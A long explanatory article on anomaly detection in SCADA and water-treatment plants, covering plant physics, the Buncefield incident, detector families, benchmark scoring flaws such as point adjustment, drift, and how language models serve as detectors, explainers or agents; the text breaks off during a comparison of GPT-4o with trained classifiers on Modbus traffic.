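# Language-model agents in SCADA anomaly detection: false alarms, missed faults and when a human should review

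## What is a SCADA system, and what counts as an anomaly in one?

A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system lets a few operators in a control room monitor and control a physical process spread over many sites, such as a water network, a gas pipeline or a power grid. It collects readings from the sites, shows them on screens and sends commands back. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that when equipment is this dispersed, collecting data centrally is as important as control. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT.

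Engineers also run detectors on these readings. These are statistical or machine-learning models that score how abnormal the data look and raise an alert when the score is high. More recently, engineers have begun using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to explain and sort the alerts and, in some cases, act on them. Whether this helps or harms depends first on how the plant works.

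### From the tank to the control room and back

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a room-sized working treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research, and many detector studies use it. In its first stage, a motorised valve (MV101) lets raw water into a tank, a pump (P101) draws it out for treatment, and a sensor (LIT101) measures the water level in the tank.

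A level sensor may work by float, radar or ultrasound. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that a transmitter then filters out noise and turns the measurement into a standard signal. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs a program written by an engineer and switches motors and valves accordingly. At remote sites, a remote terminal unit (RTU) does much the same job.

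A PLC can control equipment without instructions from the control room. *SCADA System Testbed for Cybersecurity Research Using Machine Learning Approach* (2019) describes a storage tank with one sensor at the maximum level and another at the minimum. When the water reaches the maximum, the PLC turns off the filling pump, opens the valve and starts a second pump that draws water out. At the minimum, it does the reverse. This is regulatory control, the automatic routine that keeps a process within its working range, and it normally runs without human attention.

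Meanwhile the SCADA server polls the PLC for its latest values. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as example intervals, and says the server also monitors for urgent interrupts from alarm systems in the field. The server passes the level to the operator's screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), and to the historian, a database of time-stamped readings. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that SWaT's historian recorded 51 values every second, 24 from sensors and 27 from actuators (pumps, valves and the like). Detectors usually learn from such records, and the polling interval limits what the records can contain. If a plant polls once a minute, they may not show that a pump cut out for 20 seconds.

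A command follows the same path in reverse. If the operator thinks the tank is too full, she orders pump P101 to start or changes a set point, the PLC's target value. The server forwards the order, the PLC switches its output and the motor starts. At the next poll, the screen shows the pump as "on" and gives a new level. "On" may mean only that the motor has power, so the operator needs the level and flow readings to confirm that water is moving.

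Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model. In the version that CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses, level 0 holds the field devices (here the sensor, valve and pump) and level 1 the local controllers, such as the PLC. Level 2 is local supervision, with SCADA and the operator screens, though NIST also counts the PLCs and RTUs at the field sites as SCADA hardware. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA's table, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. A language model that only explains alerts can stay at levels 4 and 5, but one that starts a pump needs a path to level 1.

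### Alarms, operators and safety systems

Regulatory control can fail, so plants add further layers of protection. The simplest is the alarm. An engineer sets a limit in advance, such as 90% full for a tank, and the control system sounds the alarm when the reading passes it. A detector's alert is based on a model's score instead, so it may occur even when all the readings are within their limits. The operator responds to both alarms and alerts, and can do things the automatic layers can't, such as phoning the pump house or sending someone to look into the tank.

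A safety instrumented system (SIS) may back up the operator. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and is designed to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a hard limit. This automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. NIST describes the SIS as often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Designers used to keep the two physically separate, but some modern systems let them communicate. SISs are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, whereas a water tank may have only a high-level switch that closes the inlet.

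These layers failed together on one tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005. *Buncefield*, a report on the causes by the British regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes the sequence. Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50. At 03:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, and the control room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The gauge had three alarms at successively higher levels, but none of them could sound because the reading never reached them. Supervisors in that control room customarily relied on the alarms, so the one on duty had no prompt to look. An independent high-level switch above all three alarms should have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it was inoperable. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor's staff had left the padlock off, apparently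 because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and shortly after 06:00 the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

The display, the alarms and the supervisor all depended on the same gauge, so when it stuck, none of them had a correct reading. The gauge had been sticking on and off since August. A flat line is normal for a tank at rest, but it was wrong at 03:05 because a delivery was under way.

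### The same reading, normal and abnormal

The physics behind that judgement is short. As *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) sets out for SWaT's first tank, the water in the tank changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow. For a tank with straight sides and floor area A, the level h after a time Δt should therefore be

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + (inflow − outflow) × Δt / A

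In an invented example with numbers larger than SWaT's, the tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, the open valve admits 100 cubic metres an hour, and the pump draws 150. With the valve open and the pump on, the tank loses 50 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls by a metre an hour, or 5 centimetres in three minutes. If the pump is off and the valve stays open, the level should rise by 10 centimetres in the same time.

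Suppose the sensor now reads 3.00 metres, and 2.95 three minutes later. With the pump on, the operator should expect this drop. With the pump off, the second reading is 15 centimetres below the prediction, but no preset alarm would sound, since the tank may pass through 2.95 metres every day. The tank may be leaking, the sensor may be wrong, or the pump may be running while its status shows "off". Real measurements are noisy, so a detector that works this way has to allow some gap between prediction and reading before it flags a problem.

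Simpler rules can catch some of the same anomalies. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) labels SWaT data as anomalous when P101 is on but the tank level doesn't change, when MV101 is open but the flow behind it stays near zero, or when a sensor fails to respond as a pump or valve changes state. The first rule would misfire if inflow matched outflow, since the level would then stay still without a fault. The full balance avoids that mistake, but it needs a flow reading on both sides of the tank.

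Even good physical checks miss some attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which rules mined from the SWaT dataset's own records flagged only 13 to 16 of its 36 attacks. The rules missed attacks on parts of the plant without meters and attacks that moved the process no further than its normal noise.

### What may lie behind an odd reading

A mismatch between level and pump shows that something is wrong, but not what. The stuck gauge at Buncefield was a sensor fault, in which the process carried on but the measurement was false. In an equipment fault, the machine itself is failing and the sensor reports this correctly. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) imitated a worn pump by partly closing a valve in its line, then checked how fast the level rose in the tank it was filling. The check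 ran only when the pump was above 99% of full speed and the tank held between 5 and 8 litres, because the expected rate was known only under those conditions. The method recognised the failing pump well, though it classed a few mild cases as severe.

Operator error can produce the same trace. If someone closes a hand valve upstream for maintenance and forgets to reopen it, MV101 will show "open" but no water will flow, even though every instrument and machine is working properly.

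Some unusual readings occur when nothing is wrong, such as when operators drain a tank for cleaning, commission a new pump, or run all the equipment at full capacity during a large fire. A detector trained on ordinary weeks may score these hours as highly unusual, and the score will be statistically correct. An alert is still a false alarm in these cases because nothing needs fixing. To recognise this, the person reading the alert usually needs information from outside the telemetry (the stream of readings and equipment states), such as a work order or the shift log.

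Finally, an attacker can choose which of these to imitate. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack by the SWaT researchers that reported a tank level lower than the true one. A PLC that receives such a reading will tend to keep filling the tank. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes another, in which the attackers fixed LIT101 at 700 millimetres and kept P101 running for 20 minutes to run the tank dry. On the screen, this looks much like Buncefield's stuck gauge, because the displayed level stays flat while the real one changes. A stuck gauge calls for an instrument technician and an attack for a security team, but an operator cannot tell from the level reading alone which has occurred.

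### Why not simply stop?

Shutting the plant down when in doubt can cause problems of its own. If the operator stops the pump (P101) but leaves the valve (MV101) open, the tank fills and may overflow. If she closes the valve but leaves the pump on, the tank empties. A shutdown is therefore a sequence of actions whose order matters. People downstream also need the water. NIST points out that many industrial processes run continuously and that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so rebooting a component, the usual remedy in an office, is mostly unacceptable.

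Restarting has its own dangers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) quotes an industry body's figure that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and a 2010 study that put half of refinery incidents in startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The fivefold figure comes from a 1992 survey of property losses. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a smaller share. It found that three of 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people. None of these figures comes from water works, but the exact ratio matters less than the reasons AIChE gives, which are not specific to the chemical industry. During a restart, hand valves may be in the wrong position, many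 steps are manual, the crew may have done it only rarely, and there is pressure to resume production. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an enforcement alert from the US environmental regulator, also calls startup a particularly vulnerable time.

A trip is still justified when a tank is about to overflow. But an unnecessary shutdown interrupts supply and adds risk, and that harm has to be weighed against the harm of missing a fault.

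### Right and wrong alerts

Each time a detector passes judgement on a stretch of data, one of four things happens.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Real anomaly** | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| **No real anomaly** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

Here a "real" anomaly is a fault, an error or an attack, so cleaning a tank belongs in the lower row. A true positive can become a false negative if a person or an automated system dismisses the alert.

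Recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. A detector that flags every minute has perfect recall but almost no precision. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are real anomalies. If a detector makes one decision a minute and one minute in 10,000 is anomalous, there will be about one anomalous minute a week and about 10,000 normal ones, any of which could trigger a false alarm. Anomalies can be much more frequent in research data. The SWaT team launched its 36 attacks within four days, an average of nine a day, which is more than any working water utility would expect.

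A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to a written prompt. It plays no part in this scoring unless someone connects it. Its developers usually build some randomness into the output, as CISA notes, so the same alert may get a different explanation each time. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a database query, a simulator or a control command, and choose its next step based on the results.

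A reading can lead to a change in the plant through five steps: detection, explanation, triage, review and action. A detector flags the flat level in the tank. An agent looks up the pump's status and the maintenance log and proposes a cause. Triage, the sorting of alerts, either passes the case to a human operator or dismisses it. If the operator receives the case, she checks the alert and the proposed cause against whatever else she can find out. Then she, or the agent if the plant allows it to act, stops the pump, calls a technician or leaves things as they are.

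## How do machine-learning detectors find anomalies in plant readings?

The tank equation predicts a level from the flows, and a large gap between the prediction and the reading suggests trouble. Most machine-learning detectors make the same comparison, but they learn to predict readings from records of the plant's normal operation. Engineers seldom have enough recorded faults and attacks to train a model to recognize them. Normal readings are repetitive, correlated and usually easier to collect, as *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out.

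### From readings to an alert

Sensors measure in different units, so the software first rescales each one, often so that its lowest training value becomes 0 and its highest 1. It then cuts the stream into windows, which are short runs of consecutive readings from all the sensors. For n readings, a window length w and a step s between window starts, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ISTGPT*, count

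number of windows = ⌊(n − w) / s⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean "round down". A day of one-second readings makes 2,880 windows of 30 seconds if they don't overlap, and 86,371 if a new one starts every second. Length matters because some anomalies only show over time. A level that stays still for ten minutes while the pump runs looks ordinary in any single reading. Zhang and colleagues make each window at least as long as the plant's working cycle, which they estimate by finding the time shift at which a signal best matches itself.

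During training, the model adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict the next reading, or reproduce the window, with little error on normal data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write the remaining steps as

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

s(t) = g(r(1), …, r(t))

alert if s(t) > τ

Here y is the reading, ŷ is the model's output and r is the error, or residual. The scoring rule g turns the errors into one number, the anomaly score s, and τ is the threshold. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one common rule, which divides each sensor's error by its usual spread and takes the largest result.

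The invented tank from earlier has a floor area of 50 square metres, and its valve is open and its pump is on. The usual spreads come from the model's errors on normal data.

| Sensor | Predicted | Measured | Error | Usual spread | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (m) | 2.95 | 2.91 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −4.0 |
| Inflow (m³/h) | 100 | 101 | +1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Outflow (m³/h) | 150 | 147 | −3 | 3 | −1.0 |

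The score is 4.0. Suppose the engineer has run the model on normal data that it didn't train on and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the resulting scores, which was 3.2. The score is above the threshold, so the detector raises an alert. The last column points to the level: two cubic metres of water seem to be missing. Without the division, the outflow error of 3 would have outweighed the level error of 0.04, although an outflow error of that size is routine.

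Taking the largest error treats the sensors one at a time, but normal errors often move together. A pressure surge may push both flow readings up, for example. Shi and colleagues use a score that allows for this, half the squared Mahalanobis distance:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

μ is the average normal error, and the matrix Σ records how much each error varies and how strongly each pair moves together. Suppose the inflow and outflow errors normally have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 spreads too high, e is about 1.2. If one is 1.5 too high and the other 1.5 too low, e is 22.5, although the largest single error is the same.

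An engineer who sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, as *PhaseNet++* (2026) also does, accepts an alert on 1% of normal windows. At one decision a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day, provided the plant keeps behaving as it did when the threshold was set.

### Four ways to describe normal operation

The oldest family is statistical monitoring. According to Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, process engineers had settled the procedure by the early 1990s. Its usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the readings normally vary together. Imagine two flow meters on one pipe. Normally they agree, so their readings lie along a line. If they show 100 and 110, the nearest point on the line is 105 and 105, and the errors are −5 and +5. With more sensors the line becomes a flat surface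 with more dimensions, and the calculation is

x̂ = U Uᵀ x,  r = x − x̂

where x is the set of readings after subtracting their training averages, and the columns of U are the directions kept. A second statistic, Hotelling's T², covers readings that stay on the surface but lie too far from its centre, as when both meters agree on 400.

Reconstruction models such as autoencoders use a neural network to compress a window of readings through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal windows should rebuild unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. Sarfraz and colleagues note that an autoencoder with only linear layers is equivalent to PCA, so any advantage over PCA has to come from nonlinear relations and patterns in time. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*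 that such scores reflect how well the model fits the signals, which may have little to do with what the controller was trying to achieve.

Forecasting models predict the next reading, and some also learn which sensors help to predict which others. The best known on plant data is GDN, which stores these relations as a graph and forecasts each sensor's readings from those of its neighbours. The version that Shi and colleagues examined combines readings in blocks of ten and predicts the next block from the previous five, so on SWaT's one-second data it uses 50 seconds of history to forecast the next ten seconds.

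The last family consists of rules and physical invariants, relations that must hold while the plant works properly. Abshari, Fu and Sridhar (2024), in *LLM-assisted Physical Invariant Extraction for Cyber-Physical Systems Anomaly Detection*, used a language model to find candidate relations in a testbed's manuals. One was the tank balance again:

rate of change of level = α × (inlet valve position) − β × (outlet valve position)

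They estimated α and β separately on several stretches of normal data and kept the rule only if the values agreed. During operation they re-estimated both in a sliding window. When an attacker faked the level reading, β fell abnormally low. The nine rules they kept gave 24 correct detections and 2 false ones, a precision of 92%. But the dataset has 58 attacks, so even if each correct detection was a different attack, the rules flagged fewer than half of them. Such rules are easy to explain to an operator, but they cover only the relations that a person or program has found.

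What a detector measures also limits what it can find. Blakely tested a change-point detector, which scores how fast readings are changing. When he froze sensors at a fixed value, the detector gave them lower anomaly scores than healthy sensors, whose readings always contain a little noise. PCA separated the same frozen sensors from normal data perfectly because their readings were far from their usual level. Buncefield's gauge stuck at a level the tank had actually reached, so a comparison of levels alone might have missed that fault too.

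### The public test data

Researchers mostly compare detectors on three public datasets. The sizes below come from Woo and colleagues.

| | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Water treatment | Water distribution | Boiler, turbine and water treatment, joined to a simulated power plant |
| Variables | 51 | 123 | 86 |
| Normal readings for training | 495,000 | 784,542 | 896,400 |
| Test readings | 449,920 | 172,800 | 284,400 |
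| Attacks | 36 in four days | Two days of attacks | 50 |
| Share of test readings under attack | 12.1% | 5.8% | 4.0% |

SWaT and WADI use real equipment, and the teams that ran them carried out the attacks. In one attack, they forced the valve MV101 open when it should have been closed, and the tank overflowed. HAI connects real controllers and equipment to a simulator. Its contents differ between studies. Abshari and colleagues count 58 attacks, and Shi and colleagues use 79 variables.

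Some studies raise the already high share of attacks further. *PhaseNet++* tests on 2,080 normal SWaT windows and 546 attack windows, so about one window in five is an attack, which inflates precision. Some also drop difficult signals. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) left out two SWaT variables and one from WADI, so its results are hard to compare with those of studies that kept them.

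A less obvious flaw is the length of the attacks. Most papers report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Studies usually calculate F1 over individual readings, so one long attack can dominate the score. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours and accounts for 36,000 of the roughly 54,600 readings under attack. A detector that flagged that attack perfectly, missed the other 35 and never raised a false alarm would have a recall of 66% and an F1 of 0.79. Woo and colleagues, who took some of the figures in their comparison from earlier papers, list an F1 of 0.81 for GDN on SWaT. That score alone can't show whether GDN found any attack besides the long one. On WADI, GDN's F1 is 0.57 because it flags only 40% of the readings under attack, though nearly all its alerts are correct.

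### How point adjustment inflates scores

Many papers use a more generous scoring method called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the evaluator credits it with detecting the whole attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the original reasoning, that an operator who gets one alert can examine the surrounding period and find the rest. This is sensible up to a point, because the plant needs somebody to notice the attack, and further alerts add little.

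The adjustment inflates the number of correct detections but leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. Suppose a 4,000-minute test contains one 600-minute attack, and a detector ignores the plant and flags 1% of minutes at random. On average, it flags 6 minutes during the attack and 34 outside it.

| | Counted minute by minute | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes credited | 6 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
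| False alarms | 34 | 34 |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

A detector that flags 1% of minutes at random has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of flagging at least one minute of a 600-minute attack. For a ten-minute attack the chance is under 10%, so the adjustment inflates scores most on data with long attacks, such as SWaT. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) shows that the adjustment also gives a detector the same recall whether its alert comes at the start of an attack or near the end, when the tank may already have overflowed.

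The same thing happens on real data. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gave every moment in WADI a random score and flagged the top 0.17%, which produced a point-adjusted F1 of 0.96. On both SWaT and WADI, random scores beat the study's best detector, an autoencoder, on point-adjusted F1 but ranked near the bottom on ordinary F1. Kim and colleagues rescored published detectors in 2022 and found the same pattern more widely. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of their benchmarks and the lowest ordinary F1. Sarfraz and colleagues then compared published deep models with PCA and other simple methods, and the simple methods did as well or better. They also replaced trained deep models with linear approximations, which performed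 about equally well.

There are several ways to repair the score. One gives credit for the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Another requires a flag within the first few moments, and a third credits only the part of the attack after the first flag. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested replacement scores on six benchmarks, none of them SWaT, WADI or HAI. None of the scores rewarded random guessing when the random detector ran only once. But when Lyu ran it repeatedly and kept its best result, one popular score became easy to game after three tries, and scores based on the ROC curve after about ten. The K% rule and scores based on precision and recall remained hard to game.

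The choice of threshold can also inflate a detector's score. Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.92 on SWaT and WADI, using the threshold that gave the highest F1. Calculating F1 requires labelled anomalies, which a plant seldom has when it first switches a detector on. Conversely, an older method such as PCA may score low just because nobody tuned it. Woo and colleagues list its F1 on SWaT as only 0.23, but Kravchik and Shabtai, whose work Blakely cites, obtained high detection rates from PCA on three public datasets after suitable preprocessing.

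### When normal changes

A threshold set from last month's data may become unreliable when normal operation changes, which engineers call drift. Suppose maintenance staff fit a stronger pump to the example tank, and it draws 160 cubic metres an hour instead of 150. A model that learned the old rate is now wrong by 10 cubic metres an hour, or 3.3 usual spreads. That exceeds the threshold of 3.2, so the detector may raise alerts whenever the new pump runs. Seasonal drift is more gradual, such as when households use more water in summer and the tank empties faster.

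Shi and colleagues took the stored errors of five published detectors on the SWaT dataset, scored them with the Mahalanobis formula and set thresholds at the 99th percentile of the training data. About 1% of normal test moments should then have exceeded the threshold, but for four of the detectors, including GDN, between 78% and 80% did. For the fifth, GeCo, which derives its rules from normal operation, the figure was 1.3%. The training and test recordings evidently differ, though the researchers could not say what had changed in the plant.

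Regularly updating the model's reference for normal readings can correct one that is out of date. Shi and colleagues recalculated μ and Σ every hour from a recent 12-hour window and measured the effect with AUC, the chance that a random attack moment scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). On WADI, three detectors that had scored close to 0.5 gained 0.20 to 0.34. But every detector whose old reference still fitted the data got worse. On SWaT, a ten-hour attack lasted long enough to enter the 12-hour window, so part of it came to count as normal. GDN's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.77, and pausing updates while alerts were frequent recovered most of the loss.

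Updating the model only where the errors had stayed high for most of the recording gave the best average, 0.81, against 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. However, the check used the whole recording, which isn't available during live monitoring. Persistent errors also don't show whether a change was legitimate. If a work order confirms that it was, an engineer can retrain the model.

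A threshold can produce more false alarms than intended even without large drift in the data. On the HAI dataset, Shi and colleagues set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.5% but got 2.19%, over four times the target. An alternative scoring rule kept to the 0.5% target but caught 38% of attack moments instead of 72%.

### How good are detectors now?

Blakely's October 2026 evaluation reflects the choice a plant has to make better than most do. He fixed the false-positive rate in advance at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds, and then measured how much each detector caught. He ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, and on recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 channels. He added the same kinds of disturbance to both, sized so that a simple limit alarm would not go off. For five of the disturbances,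 the table gives the share of disturbed moments that the best detector in each group flagged. The classical group includes PCA and change-point detection, and the neural group includes an autoencoder and a forecasting network.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
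| Sensor losing precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Small set-point changes resembling an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Artificial flow oscillation | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did much worse on the real plant, and classical detectors reached 1.00 there on seven of nine disturbances. No detector caught the replayed readings, which had been normal when the plant first produced them. The table favors the classical group because it shows the best of four classical detectors for each disturbance and the best of only two neural ones. A plant would have to choose its detector without knowing which disturbance was coming. The thresholds also came from the detectors' training data, and no detector was tuned for the particular plant.

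Blakely cannot say why performance fell, because he compared only two plants and they differ in much besides being real or simulated. But the drop is consistent with a broader benchmark he describes, in which Hartung and colleagues ran thirty methods on the same simulator and two pilot plants. Scores on the real plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. The order of the detectors carried over somewhat better in Blakely's own data, where about 78% of pairs of detectors ranked the same way on both plants. A simulator may therefore help an engineer shortlist detectors, but the detection rate has to be measured on the plant itself.

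Even in Blakely's real recordings, the plant was in steady operation for 96% of the labelled segments, with no startups, shutdowns or recorded trouble. He thinks neural models might outperform classical ones in a plant that often changes state, but he had no data to test this. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) also warns that a detector trained in one operating mode of the Tennessee Eastman plant may not work in another. These gaps matter because restarts are especially dangerous.

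Routine work can also disrupt detection. *Sherlock* (2025), a simulated power-grid dataset, includes maintenance and switching operations, and its creators obtained usable results only after filtering out the readings these operations affected. Even then, the detector GeCo found 15 of 18 attacks but raised 94 false alarms, 30 of them from harmless events, and two other detectors found no attacks. A control room can filter out the effects of its own maintenance only if someone tells the detector about the work.

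The main datasets also test for attacks, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector will notice a worn bearing or a slowly blocking filter. The attacks are scripted, so they do not adapt to the detector, and neither did Blakely's disturbances. He warns that an intruder who could query the detector and keep each change just below its threshold would be harder to catch than anything he measured.

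## How is a language model connected to the detector?

A detector gives the operator a score, a threshold crossing and perhaps the name of the sensor with the largest error. The operator still has to work out what happened. Engineers have connected language models to this process in three ways. The model can be the detector and check the plant's data for anomalies directly. It can explain what a separate detector has found. Or it can be an agent that takes the alert, looks up records, and classifies the alert or recommends a response.

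| | Model as detector | Model as explainer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Readings or network messages | The detector's finding and a summary of the evidence | The alert, then whatever it looks up |
| What raises the alert | The model | The detector | The detector |
| Can the model suppress an alert? | Yes, by classing the data as normal | Usually not | Yes, if the plant lets it dismiss alerts |
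| If the model is unavailable | No detection | An alert without an explanation | Unsorted alerts |

The SWaT attack that forced the inlet valve MV101 open until the tank overflowed shows how the three differ in practice.

### The language model as the detector

Language models work on text, so the engineer first has to turn the readings into text. A method called LLMTime writes a series of numbers as a string and has the model continue it. SigLLM, from 2024, used such forecasts to find anomalies by flagging large gaps between the forecast and the actual signal. The main attraction of both methods is that they don't need training on the plant's own data.

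In the MV101 attack, the model would receive the recent tank levels and predict the next ones. If the level had been falling and then began to rise, the readings might differ noticeably from the forecast. But the level also rises normally whenever the valve is meant to be open, and a forecast based only on the level ignores the valve. Zhang and colleagues say such methods perform poorly largely because they mostly treat each signal separately.

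Those results came from a retest on SWaT and WADI. SigLLM and LLMTime had F1 scores below 0.67 on both datasets, whether counted by reading or by attack. ISTGPT, the rival detector that Zhang and colleagues were proposing, had an F1 of 0.95 on SWaT and 0.88 on WADI, counted by reading. SigLLM was also slow, and could barely have kept up with a live plant. It took 23.3 hours on SWaT and about 38 hours on WADI, where the test recordings last 36 and 48 hours at one reading a second.

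In *Zero-Shot Power System Anomaly Detection and Mitigation Using Large Language Models*, Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun got more out of the idea by using the model only to forecast measurements. They used a standard 13-node power distribution test network running on a real-time simulator. Their software converted each measurement to a whole number and sent the last 20 values to GPT-4.1 mini for a forecast. To detect anomalies, it used ordinary statistics, dividing the gap between forecast and measurement by the typical size of recent gaps and flagging anything above 3.5. Separate checks covered spikes and lasting shifts.

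They scored the methods on one power signal, which had 51 readings under attack.

| Method | Attacked readings flagged | Average delay before the first flag |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data given to ChatGPT | 10 of 51 | 1,200 s |
| Autoencoder | 23 of 51 | 700 s |
| Small neural network | 34 of 51 | 450 s |
| Language-model forecast with simple error check | 40 of 51 | 180 s |
| Full method | 45 of 51 | 170 s |

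Most of the gain over plain ChatGPT therefore came from asking the model for a forecast and using a formula to judge what was anomalous. The number of false alarms is unknown because Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun did not report precision. Their data labelled only the attacks, so a correctly flagged load spike would have counted as a mistake. That is a fair reason, but a language model later sorted the flagged events by type and classed most as normal or minor changes in load. An operator would probably call many of those false alarms.

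The set-up also helped the forecasts because the model worked from normal sequences, and the program then compared those forecasts with data that included the attacks. A live grid supplies only one stream, so once manipulated readings enter the 20-value window, the forecast may start to follow them and the gap between forecast and readings may shrink.

### Network messages as text

A detector can also watch the messages that carry readings and commands. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tried this with Modbus, a common protocol that SCADA servers use to read values from PLCs and write commands to them. For each message, their software kept six facts: the direction, the function code (which distinguishes reading from writing), the device addressed, the length, the time since the previous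 message and any error code. It sorted lengths and times into a few bins. A request to read from device 1, of medium length and after a long pause, becomes a string like this:

DIR:C2S FC:3 UNIT:U1 LEN:B2 IAT:B4 EX:0

The software sent each string to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a security analyst for a power grid, explained the six fields and gave a few examples. They described reading as generally normal, and unexpected writing, irregular timing and malformed codes as suspicious. GPT-4o returned "normal" or "critical", a one-sentence reason and a confidence score. The score did not affect the label, but the researchers kept it for testing the explanations.

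If the tank's controller used Modbus, an attacker's command to open MV101 would be a write, and the prompt would push the model towards "critical". But an operator's legitimate command to open the valve could produce the same string. The model also never receives the values inside the messages, so a reply containing a false tank level looks the same as one containing the true level. The method can only separate attacks from normal traffic if their messages differ in type, size or timing.

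Kong and colleagues tested it on two public datasets, CIC Modbus 2023 and an older one by LeMay and Fernandez. The CIC dataset includes scanning, message floods, false data, replayed messages and forced writes. Every message sent during an attack counted as critical, even if it was routine. For comparison, they trained four other methods on labelled messages from the same datasets: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; logistic regression; KAN, a type of neural network; and DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier. GPT-4o had no such training. Recall and F1 below refer to the critical messages.

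| Method | CIC accuracy | CIC recall | CIC F1 | LeMay accuracy | LeMay recall | LeMay F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9756 | 0.8824 | 0.9341 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 0.9994 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9669 | 0.8612 | 0.9207 | 0.9965 | 1.0000 | 0.9969 |
| KAN | 0.9718 | 0.8729 | 0.9288 | 0.9972 | 0.9966 | 0.9975 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9739 | 0.8791 | 0.9326 | 0.9965 | 0.9950 | 0.9968 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.9842 | 0.9625 | 0.9804 | 0.9822 | 1.0000 | 0.9838 |

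On LeMay, GPT-4o caught essentially every critical message but made about 25 times as many errors as LightGBM, all of them false alarms. The CIC figures are inconsistent with one another, though they appear to show GPT-4o beating every trained method, which would be remarkable for a model given only a prompt.

Recall and F1 together determine precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

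For GPT-4o on CIC, this gives 0.999. For every 1,000 critical messages, the model missed about 37.5 and raised about one false alarm, so about 97% of its errors were misses. The paper's text describes the reverse, with errors "dominated by a small number of false positives" and few misses. The difference matters to a plant because a false alarm takes up the operator's time, while a miss leaves the attack running.

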